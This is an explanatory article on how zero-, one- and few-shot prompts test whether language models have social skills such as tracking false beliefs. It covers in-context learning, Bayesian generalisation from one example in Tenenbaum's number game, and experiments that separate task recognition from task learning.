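# Zero-shot and one-shot generalisation as tests of whether language models have learned a social skill

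## What zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot tests measure

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous collection of writing to continue the text a user gives it, called the prompt. To test whether a model can do a task, a researcher describes the task in the prompt and includes either no worked examples (a zero-shot test), one (one-shot) or several (few-shot). These examples, called demonstrations, include the correct answers. Psychologists and computer scientists now use such tests to ask whether models have social skills, such as working out what somebody believes.

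The following zero-shot test of that kind uses a story modelled on one in BigToM, a set of questions that Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) published in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*.

> Read the story, then answer the question in a few words, giving the letter of your choice.
>
> Noor works in a café. A customer wants a cappuccino with oat milk, so Noor pours oat milk into a jug and goes to deal with another order. A colleague empties the jug and fills it with almond milk. Noor does not see this.
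>
> What does Noor think the jug contains? (a) Almond milk. (b) Oat milk.

The one-shot version puts a solved story in front of the new one:

> Read the story, then answer the question in a few words, giving the letter of the option you choose.
>
> Kofi, a fisherman, mended his net last night. While he is away from the boat, some monkeys play with the net and rip it. Kofi does not see them. What does Kofi think about his net? (a) It is whole. (b) It is torn. Answer: (a) It is whole.
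>
> Noor works in a café. (The rest of her story, the question and the options follow as before.)

The correct answer about Noor is oat milk in both prompts. The only difference between the prompts is the Kofi paragraph, which shows the format of an answer and makes clear that the question is about what Kofi believes, not the actual state of the net. Kofi also keeps believing what was true at the start, and a model could apply that pattern to Noor without keeping track of what she saw.

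Noor's story is a false-belief task. In the classic version, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used with children in 1985, Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Children who answer from their own knowledge say the box. To answer correctly, they have to reason from Sally's belief that the toy is still in the basket. Psychologists take a correct answer as a sign of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour.

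A false-belief story needs a true-belief control. The control changes one sentence so that Noor sees her colleague swap the oat milk for almond milk, which makes almond milk the right answer. A model that missed the swap would say oat milk in both versions, and so would get the false-belief version right without tracking what Noor believes. Gandhi and colleagues therefore gave credit for a false-belief answer only when the model also got the control right.

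### The GPT-3 definitions

The standard definitions come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3 and ordered the ways of setting a task by how much task-specific data each needs. Fine-tuning needs the most. It further adjusts a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output, using thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In the few-shot setting, the weights stay fixed and the prompt holds as many demonstrations as will fit, usually 10 to 100 for GPT-3. The one-shot setting allows a single demonstration and a description of the task in words, while the zero-shot setting allows only the description.

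Brown and colleagues treated one-shot tests as a separate category because they resemble the way people are given some tasks. Someone who hires workers online for a small job commonly shows them one finished example. Without an example, the job can be "unfairly hard" even for a person. For example, a request for a table of world records in the 200 metres doesn't specify what the columns should be. They concluded that one-shot, and sometimes zero-shot, gives the fairest comparison with human performance.

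Their results also show that much of a demonstration's help can come from conveying the form of the task. On TriviaQA, a quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstration, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, the corresponding scores were 14.4%, 25.3% and 41.5%. The demonstrations were at most a few dozen unrelated questions, so GPT-3 did not learn the missing facts from them. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions, or the style of the expected answers, were unlike what the model had met in training, and that it adapted once it had examples. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, its score fell from 76.2% with no demonstration to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with several. The demonstrations recast the task as filling in a blank, and one was apparently too few to make the new format clear. So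 a gap between zero-shot and one-shot scores on Noor's story, in either direction, may have little to do with understanding beliefs.

### Learning without a change of weights

In-context learning is the usual name for a change in a model's behaviour that comes from the prompt, without retraining. Whatever the model learned from an example is lost at the next call unless the prompt includes that example again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as one of the method's disadvantages.

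A prompt can still act rather like training, and Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked out in what sense. A language model is a stack of blocks. In a simplified block, an attention layer gathers information from the whole prompt into a vector, and a weight matrix W then multiplies that vector. Write a for the vector when the prompt lacks the demonstration and a + δ for the vector when the prompt includes it. Adding the demonstration changes the product from Wa to W(a + δ). Now leave the demonstration out and alter the matrix, from W to W + ΔW, where

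ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Since aᵀa equals ‖a‖², multiplying a by the new matrix gives the same result, Wa + Wδ. The block with the demonstration therefore produces exactly what a slightly retrained block would produce without the demonstration, although no retraining takes place. This equality holds for any text in the prompt, helpful or not, so it does not show whether the demonstration has given the model a general rule about belief or a trick that works for only one question.

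Brown and colleagues meant their three terms to be neutral on whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one it learned in training. But *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often reserve "in-context learning" for cases where the model seems to learn something new. Brown and colleagues described a spectrum. At one end, the training data already contain demonstrations just like those in the test. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style. At the far end, it learns a skill from scratch. They placed the use of made-up words near that end. Given a definition of "Gigamuru" as a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote a sentence about an uncle who had given one as a gift. By contrast, a model must learn to translate during training, and demonstrations in the prompt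 can only draw on that ability.

False-belief stories are surely closer to translation, because fiction is full of people who were out of the room when something important happened. If one example about a fishing net improves a model's answer about milk, the example most likely picked out an ability, or a habit, that the model already had. The result can still be interesting, since the question is what the model already had.

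### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

The definitions above are based on the number of demonstrations in the prompt. "Zero-shot" also has two other meanings, and readers can easily mistake a result under one meaning for a result under another.

In an older usage, "zero-shot" means that the model has had no training on the target task. An image classifier that has learned to recognise horses, and has a description of zebras as striped horses, does zero-shot recognition when it identifies its first zebra. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, applied a strict version of this idea to a language model with 137 billion parameters. They sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters by task type, gave the model extra training on all clusters but one, and tested it on the remaining one. Before testing whether the model could tell that one sentence follows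 from another, they removed every dataset of that type from the extra training, along with the paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks are so similar. Earlier researchers had often excluded only the dataset they were testing on.

Wei and colleagues also tested their model with demonstrations in the prompt, so a task could be new to the model's extra training even though the test was few-shot. The reverse is common with social tests. A model may have trained on thousands of false-belief stories and then be given Noor's with no demonstration, and its score would still be "zero-shot" by the GPT-3 definition.

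In research on cooperation, "zero-shot" can also mean that the partner is new. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, sought to train programs to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game, well with partners they had never met, including people. In the usual training method, self-play, a program practises with copies of itself. The copies tend to settle on private conventions, such as using a hint about a red card to mean "throw away your oldest card", which fail with a partner who doesn't know them. Researchers test for this by comparing the average score of partners who trained together (self-play) with that of partners who trained separately (cross-play). A large gap means that the players relied on arbitrary conventions.

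In most such studies, the "strangers" come from the same code, run again from a different random starting point. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this makes them too familiar. They varied the details of the code and paired players across eleven versions in a cooperative game called Yokai. The average score was 4.85 for players from different versions and 4.89 for players from the same version. This is not a meaningful difference, but the study covered only one game and one training method. Zero-shot here means that the players have had no previous contact with their partners. They have practised the game extensively, and none of them is a language model.

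### What "zero" leaves out

A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, but the model has already seen plenty in training. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and Wikipedia, which Brown and colleagues conceded is far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. A good deal of it must describe people misunderstanding, hinting, apologising and lying.

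The training data may also contain test items or close relatives of them, which is called contamination. Brown and colleagues looked for it by flagging any item that shared a run of about 13 words with the training text, then scoring GPT-3 on the remaining items. The search flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but scores on the unflagged items were mostly close to those on the full benchmark. Many flags were false alarms. For three reading tests, the training data contained the passages but not the questions and answers. However, the training text did contain 132 of the Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, in a different format from the test.

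A search for runs of words shared between a test and the training data finds copies, but it would miss the Sally-Anne story retold with new characters and a jug of milk. Such retellings are the more serious worry for social tests, because there are few plots and the psychology literature repeats them constantly. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe another problem, which they call "training away". A researcher publishes a story that a commercial model gets wrong, the company updates the model on that story or similar ones, and the model does better on the next test. They compare this to a calculator that looks up products in a stored table and adds an entry after each mistake, so its score rises although it still cannot multiply. They recommend testing openly available models that nobody is updating, but hardly anyone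 can do this with the strongest systems because they are closed.

Post-training, the further training that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant, also affects zero-shot scores. Developers train the model to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or reward it for producing them (reinforcement learning). Wei and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to improve zero-shot performance, phrasing each task as an instruction. Their model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given demonstrations. When they trained on the same tasks without the instructions, the model did substantially worse on new ones. Among models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, training with instructions lowered scores on unfamiliar tasks. A zero-shot score thus depends partly on how well a model follows instructions, not only on the skill being tested. *A Philosophical Introduction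 to Language Models* (2024) likewise credits reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward, with much of the gain in zero-shot ability.

Post-training may particularly affect social tests because it rewards cooperative conversation, which already involves guessing what the other person wants. Hu, Sosa and Ullman cite a 2023 comparison in which instruction-trained models outscored children aged seven to ten on several theory-of-mind tasks, while raw models did not. They add that the comparison rarely included both a raw model and its own post-trained version, so size or design could explain the difference. Post-training could also lower scores. A model with a strong habit of treating everything the user mentions as relevant may give too much weight to a misleading label that a story includes only as a trap.

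A zero-shot prompt can still elicit chain of thought, which is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. *Dive into Deep Learning*, a textbook first posted in 2021, describes two ways to elicit it. The prompt can contain demonstrations that include the intermediate steps, or it can contain no demonstrations and add the words "Let's think step by step". The second method counts as zero-shot, but it is a different test from one in which the model must answer immediately. A demonstration that includes the steps gives the model far more information than Kofi's bare answer does, because the model can copy the line of argument as well as the format.

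### Passing the test and having the skill

If a model answers correctly about Noor, with and without Kofi, and also gets the control right, people may still disagree about whether it has theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman think that much of this disagreement comes from two senses of "have". In one, a model has theory of mind if it gives the answers that people give. In the other, it must also reach them by the same kind of computation. For example, an engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass a well-known test of self-recognition if it were placed in front of a mirror with a dot on it. This wouldn't show that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is worthless for children.

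Language models can be right for the wrong reason in subtler ways. In one example, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model may correctly answer that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually kept there, without taking into account what Anne believes.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman want researchers to study the computation behind the behaviour. That is a reasonable ideal, but psychologists have not met it for people either. Some theorists hold that we reason from something like a theory of other minds, others that we imagine ourselves in the other person's place, and others that we read mental states fairly directly off behaviour. A more workable standard is to judge behaviour across a wide range of situations. On this view, a social skill is an ability to infer, predict or fit in with what other people think, mean, expect or do,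 in situations not met before. The fork-and-kitchen model fails by that standard when Anne leaves her fork in the bedroom and Sally takes it to the kitchen. A model that tracks belief should change its answer if Noor turns round in time to see the swap, but keep it if the story has soup instead of milk.

Testing a wider range of variations can also mislead, since a harder variation may require something besides the skill. Models that coped with a story about a mislabelled opaque bag often failed when the bag was made transparent. Gandhi and colleagues found that the 2023 version of GPT-4 got such stories right once they added a line stating that the character could see through the container. Its mistake had been about what a transparent bag lets a person see, though critics had taken such failures as proof that models had never understood belief. In a later experiment that Hu, Sosa and Ullman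 cite, human participants also did worse on the altered stories, though not as badly as the models.

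## Why generalising from one example can reveal an abstract rule

The solved story about Kofi's net fits many rules. The right answer might be what the character last saw, what was true when the story began, the more cheerful option, or simply option (a). Most people who read it and then turn to Noor will go by what Noor last saw, but the Kofi story alone doesn't determine that choice. Anyone who extends a single example as others do must therefore already hold suitable abstractions, in this case something like "people believe what they last had a chance to see".

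Generalising from one example is especially interesting mainly because one example rules out almost none of the plausible wrong rules, so if the learner still chooses a sensible rule, we learn something about the learner. Twenty examples would let it eliminate most of the wrong ones.

To generalise at all, a learner has to consider some rules more plausible than others before seeing any example. Suppose that a rule can be any set of whole numbers from 1 to 100, and that 60 belongs to the set. About 6 × 10²⁹ sets meet that condition. Exactly half of them contain 70, and the same is true of every other number except 60. A learner who considered all the sets equally likely would therefore have learned nothing about any number except 60. More examples would not help such a learner generalise, because half of the sets that contain 60, 80, 10 and 30 also contain 70.

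### Bayes' rule and the size principle

The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum devised the number game in the late 1990s to study this. A hidden computer program accepts some numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees one or more numbers that the program accepts, and judges how likely it is to accept others. *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* describes an experiment in which eight people rated 30 test numbers on each trial. After seeing only 60, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 50 slightly higher than 51, and 63 slightly higher than 43. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they rated multiples of ten near 1 and everything else near 0, even though "multiples of five" would have fitted too. After 60, 52, 57 and 55, they gave high ratings to nearby numbers, and their ratings fell below one half about two or three numbers beyond the examples.

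Tenenbaum explained all this with Bayes' rule. Write h for a hypothesis about which numbers the program accepts, and X for the examples. The prior, P(h), is how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. The likelihood, P(X | h), is how probable the examples would be if the hypothesis were true. The probability of the hypothesis after seeing the examples is then

P(h | X) = P(X | h) P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) P(h′)

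where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Now assume that the program picks its examples at random from the numbers it accepts. A hypothesis with |h| members gives each of them probability 1/|h|, so it gives n examples probability 1/|h|ⁿ if they all belong to it, and zero if any does not. Tenenbaum called this the size principle. Among the hypotheses that fit, small ones gain on large ones, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. If the program really accepted every even number, it would be a strange coincidence for four random picks all to end in zero.

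Here is the calculation for three hypotheses with equal priors.

| Hypothesis | Members | Probability after 60 | Probability after 60, 80, 10, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of ten | 10 | 0.474 | 0.998 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.095 | 0.002 |
| Numbers from 55 to 65 | 11 | 0.431 | 0 |

After the first example, 60, the likelihoods are 1/10 for multiples of ten, 1/50 for even numbers and 1/11 for the interval. Dividing each by their sum, about 0.211, gives the third column. After four examples, the interval is ruled out, and multiples of ten are favoured over even numbers by (50/10)⁴, or 625 to 1.

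To judge a new number, the learner adds up the probabilities of the hypotheses that contain it. After seeing only 60, it gives 50 a probability of 0.569, 63 a probability of 0.431, and both 51 and 43 a probability of 0. Tenenbaum's participants ranked the numbers in the same order, although their judgments were less extreme. His full model had 5,083 hypotheses, made up of 33 mathematical properties, such as being prime or ending in a particular digit, and every interval of consecutive numbers. The learner's main contribution is to consider only these hypotheses, which are a tiny fraction of the possible sets.

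The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. Tenenbaum also tested a model that used only the smallest set that fitted the examples, instead of averaging over hypotheses. It accounted for 47% and generalised far too little after one example, because the smallest set containing 60 is 60 alone. A model that averaged over hypotheses but ignored their size accounted for 74%. It matched people's ratings well after one example, but its predictions did not sharpen after four.

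### A guest at the door

Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) meant the theory in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* to cover both a doctor judging which hormone levels are healthy and a robin judging which worms are good to eat. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues extended the size principle to moral rules. They found that people who saw a single violation, in which somebody deliberately caused an outcome, inferred that the rule forbade causing the outcome but not allowing it. The size principle favours this rule because it covers fewer cases than a rule against causing or allowing the outcome.

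Ayars and Nichols (2017) offered a further explanation in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*. They suggested that people come to expect a new rule to forbid an act because most of the rules they have already learned do. Psychologists use the term "overhypothesis" for such an expectation about what kind of rule to look for.

In a made-up example, twenty people are coming to dinner, including the four who live in the house. A guest arrives and sees one of the residents take off his shoes. Perhaps everyone takes their shoes off here, or only the residents do, or only this man does because his shoes are muddy. The size principle gives these hypotheses likelihoods of 1/20, 1/4 and 1. With equal priors, their probabilities are 0.04, 0.19 and 0.77, so the guest keeps their shoes on.

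A guest who has visited many homes would start with unequal priors, say 0.90 for "everyone", 0.08 for "the residents" and 0.02 for "this man alone". The probability of "everyone" then ends up at 0.53, with the rest split evenly between the other two hypotheses, so the guest takes off their shoes. Both guests saw the same thing and reasoned in the same way, and differed only in their experience of other people's homes. Young children readily take one adult's action as the way things are done, and presumably they also rely on expectations of some sort.

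The size principle may not even apply to the guest's example. In the number game, the program shows only numbers that it accepts, but the guest is watching whoever happens to come in and would also have seen someone keep their shoes on. If the man was just the next person to arrive, he was equally likely to take off his shoes under all three hypotheses, so the experienced guest's probability for "everyone" stays at 0.90. What a learner should infer from an example depends on how the example was obtained, and prompts for language models seldom specify this.

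### People and language models in the number game

In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) tested o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, on the number game. They used 255 sets of one to four numbers for which people's answers were already public. For each set, they asked the model about every number from 1 to 100 and averaged ten runs. They call generalising from one number "one-shot", but the number is part of the question, so the test is zero-shot by the GPT-3 definitions.

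Given a single number (15, 10 or 43), people accepted a mixture of nearby numbers and numbers with a shared property, such as multiples of five. o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had been given. Bazigaran and Sohn measured the distance between each set of answers and the Bayesian model's predictions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The average was 0.36 for people and 0.56 for o1-mini. o1-mini's distance was largest for single numbers, and by four examples it was about the same as people's. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B were less systematic. DeepSeek-V3 mostly accepted only the numbers in the prompt, while Llama-3-8B often accepted nearly everything.

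Bazigaran and Sohn then altered the Bayesian model to see which version best described each group. The version that best fit people's answers averaged over hypotheses and had a strong but not total preference for mathematical rules over intervals. The version closest to o1-mini ignored priors and picked the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, and they concluded that o1-mini reasons this way. That conclusion may be premature. After one number, the hypothesis with the highest likelihood is the set containing only that number, so this version predicts a "no" for every other number. It would therefore fit any language model that tends to answer "no" when uncertain, however that model reasons.

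Such habits vary widely. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues tested five models on 146 of the same sets in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025). People accepted 24% of the numbers. With a plain prompt, Llama-3-8B accepted 85% and GPT-3.5 4%. None of the five models showed much sign of the size principle, either in this game or in a version with cities, where Austin, Dallas and Houston should suggest Texas rather than the whole United States. GPT-4o did slightly better once it had three or four examples.

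Padmanabhan and colleagues then added a list of each number's properties to the prompt, for instance that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two. GPT-4o's preference for the smallest set that fit the examples now grew with the number of examples, much as people's did. GPT-4o could already identify nearly all of these properties when asked directly, but the list supplied the abstractions that a learner is supposed to bring to the task. It could choose sensibly among candidate rules once the prompt listed them, but did not produce them when given only the question.

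More recent models can err in the opposite direction. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models on 258 psychology experiments, including the number game. When told that the program had produced 15, 39 and 35, only 18% of people thought 41 was likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in all ten runs, giving as their reason that all the numbers are odd. People's answer is defensible. If the rules "numbers from 15 to 39" and "odd numbers" are equally probable beforehand, the first is eight times as probable after seeing the three numbers, and it excludes 41, although slightly wider intervals include it.

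Wu and colleagues chose this item because the models disagreed so sharply with people on it. Only eleven people had answered it. It also has three examples, so it does not settle whether these models still fail to generalise from one. Ten identical answers from one model are weaker evidence than ten identical answers from ten people, because repeated runs of Claude Opus varied only about a tenth as much as people's answers did across the experiments.

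The Bayesian model predicts people's answers less accurately than Tenenbaum's data from eight participants suggested. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, tested it on 51 sets from the larger dataset and found a correlation of 0.66 with people's answers, compared with about 0.95 for Tenenbaum (equivalent to his 91%). Given 66 and 78, for example, the model puts more than half its probability on multiples of six, which people mostly miss.

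Lake and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 100,000 games generated from the Bayesian model. Its predictions became almost identical to the Bayesian model's. Further training on human answers raised its correlation with people's answers to 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the same network trained on human answers alone. This kind of network can therefore generalise from one number if its training has given it suitable expectations.

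### From active to passive

An English speaker who hears "It blorked that" can infer that "That was blorked by it" is also grammatical, without knowing what "blork" means. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) tested whether people and models make this inference. Their participants learned from active sentences which nouns could blork and which could be blorked. Once they had got at least 90% of a block of practice sentences right, they placed the nouns in new sentences, half of which were passive.

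In one experiment, white things blorked red things, a pattern that matches no English verb. In another, buildings blorked vehicles, which is a little like "house" or "shelter". The 40 people in each experiment did about as well on passive sentences as on active ones, but all the models did worse on the passives. Wilson and Frank then gave the models sentences in which humans blorked drinks, as they might sip or gulp them. BERT, a model from 2018, no longer showed a reliable drop, and Llama 3.2 1B did better on the passives than the actives. Wilson and Frank concluded that people had used a rule about the form of sentences, while the models succeeded only when they could treat "blork" like a verb they knew.

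Wilson and Frank retrained the models' weights on many active sentences, so this was not a one-shot test. Their largest model also had only 2.8 billion parameters. Both limitations make the result weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026, but it shows how a model can seem to have an abstract rule when it has something narrower. For example, a model might work out a new household's rule about shoes because many stories mention such rules, but fail to work out that the household expects guests to knock on the table before sitting down.

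### What success and failure can show

If a model generalises from one example as people do, then by the argument above it already had the abstraction, so the example cannot have taught it. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, studied what examples do inside small open models. They gave each model four words from a category, such as birds or prime numbers, and recorded how the first three changed its internal representation of the fourth.

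Lepori and colleagues could predict much of that change by averaging the representations of the four words and applying one fixed transformation for every category. The transformation also worked for categories they had left out when fitting it. They think that a model learns during training which features usually matter for grouping things, such as being a bird rather than having a vowel as the second letter, and that the examples then strengthen the features they share. They acknowledge that this gives a model no way to form a truly new concept. But most of their categories were familiar, so the experiment could hardly have revealed another mechanism if there was one.

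It is less clear whether ordinary training also produces overhypotheses. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) examines this for early word learning and reports that models retrieve exemplars without forming overhypotheses. It cites theoretical work by Kawata and colleagues, who found that varied training data lead a transformer to learn a method that generalises, while uniform data lead it to learn a shortcut based on position.

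A model can also succeed with the wrong rule. After seeing 60 as an example, a learner who infers "even numbers" and one who infers "multiples of ten" will both accept 70, so distinguishing them requires a number such as 62, which only the first will accept. The true-belief control likewise distinguishes between rules that would produce the same answer to Noor's story.

Failure is harder still to interpret, because caution may be the right response to one example. Lake and colleagues note that it is hard to predict anything confidently from the number 60 alone, and Tenenbaum's participants had only weak preferences. A yes-or-no question turns weak preferences into firm answers. In the three-hypothesis calculation, a learner who says yes to any number with a probability above one half accepts 50 and rejects 63, although their probabilities are fairly close. Averaging the answers of a dozen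 people with different thresholds produces a gradual change from acceptance to rejection. Ten runs of one model may produce an abrupt change, even if its preferences are similar.

A wrong answer can also come from a rule that fits the examples. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied people's mistakes on ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out how one grid in each pair turns into the other. They found short programs that reproduced about half of the mistakes they examined. Of the reproduced mistakes, 1.7% followed a rule that agreed with every example and gave a different answer only on the test grid. A further 20.9% followed a rule that agreed with some of the examples. Valid alternative rules were therefore rare, but ARC puzzles usually have two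 to five examples, chosen to pin down the answer, and a single example leaves more room for alternatives.

So if a model gets Noor right after seeing Kofi, the claim that it "has learned" to track beliefs can only be about its training. Supporting that claim requires questions on which rival rules give different answers, and a comparison with the same model's answers when the prompt has no example. To show learning from the example itself, a researcher needs a rule that training could not have supplied. Even then, the model will draw on earlier expectations about what rules are like. Before concluding from a failure that the model lacks the abstraction, researchers should ask the question in several ways, since GPT-4o's answers in the number game changed considerably once the prompt mentioned properties it had already learned.

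## How a test separates a skill from the help an example gives

Suppose a model gets Noor's story wrong when the story appears alone and right when Kofi's story comes before it. Kofi's story contains a little social reasoning, but also other things that could explain the improvement.

An example can show a model what form its answer should take. A scoring program usually searches the output for a specific item, such as a letter in brackets, and gives no credit for a sensible answer that lacks it. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a similar fault in common software for scoring GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The software took the last number in the output as the answer, but models working without examples often put their answer in a box, as instructed. After the scoring was corrected, recent models such as Qwen2.5-72B generally did at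 least as well with no examples as with eight. Older models, such as LLaMA2-7B, still gained from the examples, probably because the worked solutions supplied steps the models had trouble producing themselves.

An example also shows which answers are possible. This matters little for Noor, because the prompt lists both options, but it would matter if the question were just "What will Noor do next?" The example may also suggest which answer is likely. A model inclined to repeat option (a) from Kofi's example would wrongly choose almond milk for Noor, while one inclined to choose the answer that fits an outdated belief, as in Kofi's example, would correctly choose oat milk.

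A model can copy an example's reasoning if the example spells it out. Gandhi and colleagues warned that such copying was enough to solve most of their questions, so a higher score after a worked example does not necessarily mean better theory of mind.

### Recognising a task and learning one

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the correct answers in demonstrations matter by replacing them with random ones, so that a positive film review might be labelled "negative". The study used six models, the largest being GPT-3, and tested each in two ways, with 16 demonstrations per prompt and up to 26 sets of questions. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones, and the models still did better than with no demonstrations.

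Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the texts in the demonstrations with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups Min and colleagues compared. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Removing the pairing of texts with labels altogether left little or none of the demonstrations' benefit. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had already learned to associate good reviews with the word "positive", and that the demonstrations mainly helped them find the right task.

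Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, called this task recognition and distinguished it from task learning, which is picking up a link between questions and answers that training did not supply. Write x for the new question, y for its answer, and (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ) for the demonstrations. If a model only recognises tasks, then

p(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)) = p(y | x, {x₁, …, xₖ}, {y₁, …, yₖ})

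The right-hand side keeps the questions and answers but drops which answer belongs to which question, so such a model would make the same prediction if somebody shuffled the answers.

To measure task learning, Pan and colleagues removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as 0 for "positive" and 1 for "negative", which they reassigned for every prompt. They tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 sets of questions. With random labels, even models of 350 million parameters beat chance, but scores did not rise with model size or the number of demonstrations. With symbols, scores rose with both. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with symbols as with correct words. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that a model might do this by matching each symbol to a concept it already had, which would be an advanced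 kind of recognition.

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) found in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* that Min's result does not hold for all models. They reversed every label in the demonstrations instead of randomising them, and scored the models against the true labels. A model that follows the reversed labels scores far below 50%, while one that ignores them keeps its usual score. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, but small models' scores barely changed. Extra training on instructions made models less likely to follow the reversed labels. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, whereas Flan-PaLM, the same model with that training, never fell below the level of guessing.

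Small models have since become more capable, but they are still not good at learning reversed labels from examples. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5% with no examples, 79.3% with eight correctly labelled examples and 52.8% with eight whose labels were reversed. On one set of film reviews it scored 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with reversed ones, so the reversed examples disrupted its usual rule but did not get it to adopt the opposite one. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed substantially more examples to adopt reversed labels than to adopt a persona.

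There is also evidence of the distinction inside models. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in Llama 3, Qwen and Yi models. Some heads moved the model's internal state towards the set of possible labels, and others moved it towards the correct label within that set.

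*Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a one-shot test of recognition. The prompt pairs Germany with Berlin and then gives Japan, and the researchers check whether "Berlin" makes the word "capital" appear inside the model. For film reviews, the corresponding word, "sentiment", did not appear very clearly.

The models in these experiments needed many examples to learn an unfamiliar code, so if Kofi's story alone helps a model with Noor's, recognition is the more likely explanation.

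### Changing the example

To find out what an example contributes, researchers can change one thing about it and test the model again. The simplest control is an example that shows only the format:

> Ama's shop sells bread and candles. What can people buy there? (a) Bread. (b) Shoes. Answer: (a) Bread.

The example about Ama's shop shows how to answer and does not mention anybody's beliefs. Suppose a model scores 60% on false-belief questions with no example, 75% after the example about Ama's shop and 80% after the one about Kofi's net. Kofi's story seems to add 20 points, but 15 of them need no social explanation, because the example about Ama's shop adds as many. The 75% is also a better estimate than the 60% of what the model can do without social help, because some of its errors without an example were about how to answer.

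The other five points may not reflect a social skill either. If the test has 200 questions and we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about four points, so a five-point gap could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to about two points and the gap is less likely to be chance, but it could still come from a habit of repeating outdated beliefs.

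How much of an example's benefit comes from its format varies greatly between tasks. Cheng and colleagues replaced the questions and solutions in their maths examples with "xxx", leaving only the phrase that introduces the final answer. Under the faulty scoring, these examples still helped, but most of the benefit disappeared when that phrase was blanked out too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with pictures in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*.

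Wang and colleagues showed models pictures of animals and asked how many legs each animal had. Some pictures were ordinary, and others showed oddities such as a three-legged peacock. Models often answered "2" for the peacock, apparently from their knowledge of birds. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 32B, an open model released in 2025, after different sets of 16 demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy on leg counting |
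|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Counting animals' legs | 54.4% |
| Counting abstract shapes | 43.5% |
| Naming the colours of animals | 34.6% |
| Naming the shapes of traffic signs | 25.2% |
| Counting legs, with blank pictures | 28.4% |

The format explains none of the gain here, since the score fell slightly when the pictures were replaced with blank ones and the questions and answers stayed the same. However, a blank picture with the answer "3" may be confusing as well as uninformative. Counting abstract shapes gave about half the benefit of counting legs, so part of the gain apparently came from the reminder to count.

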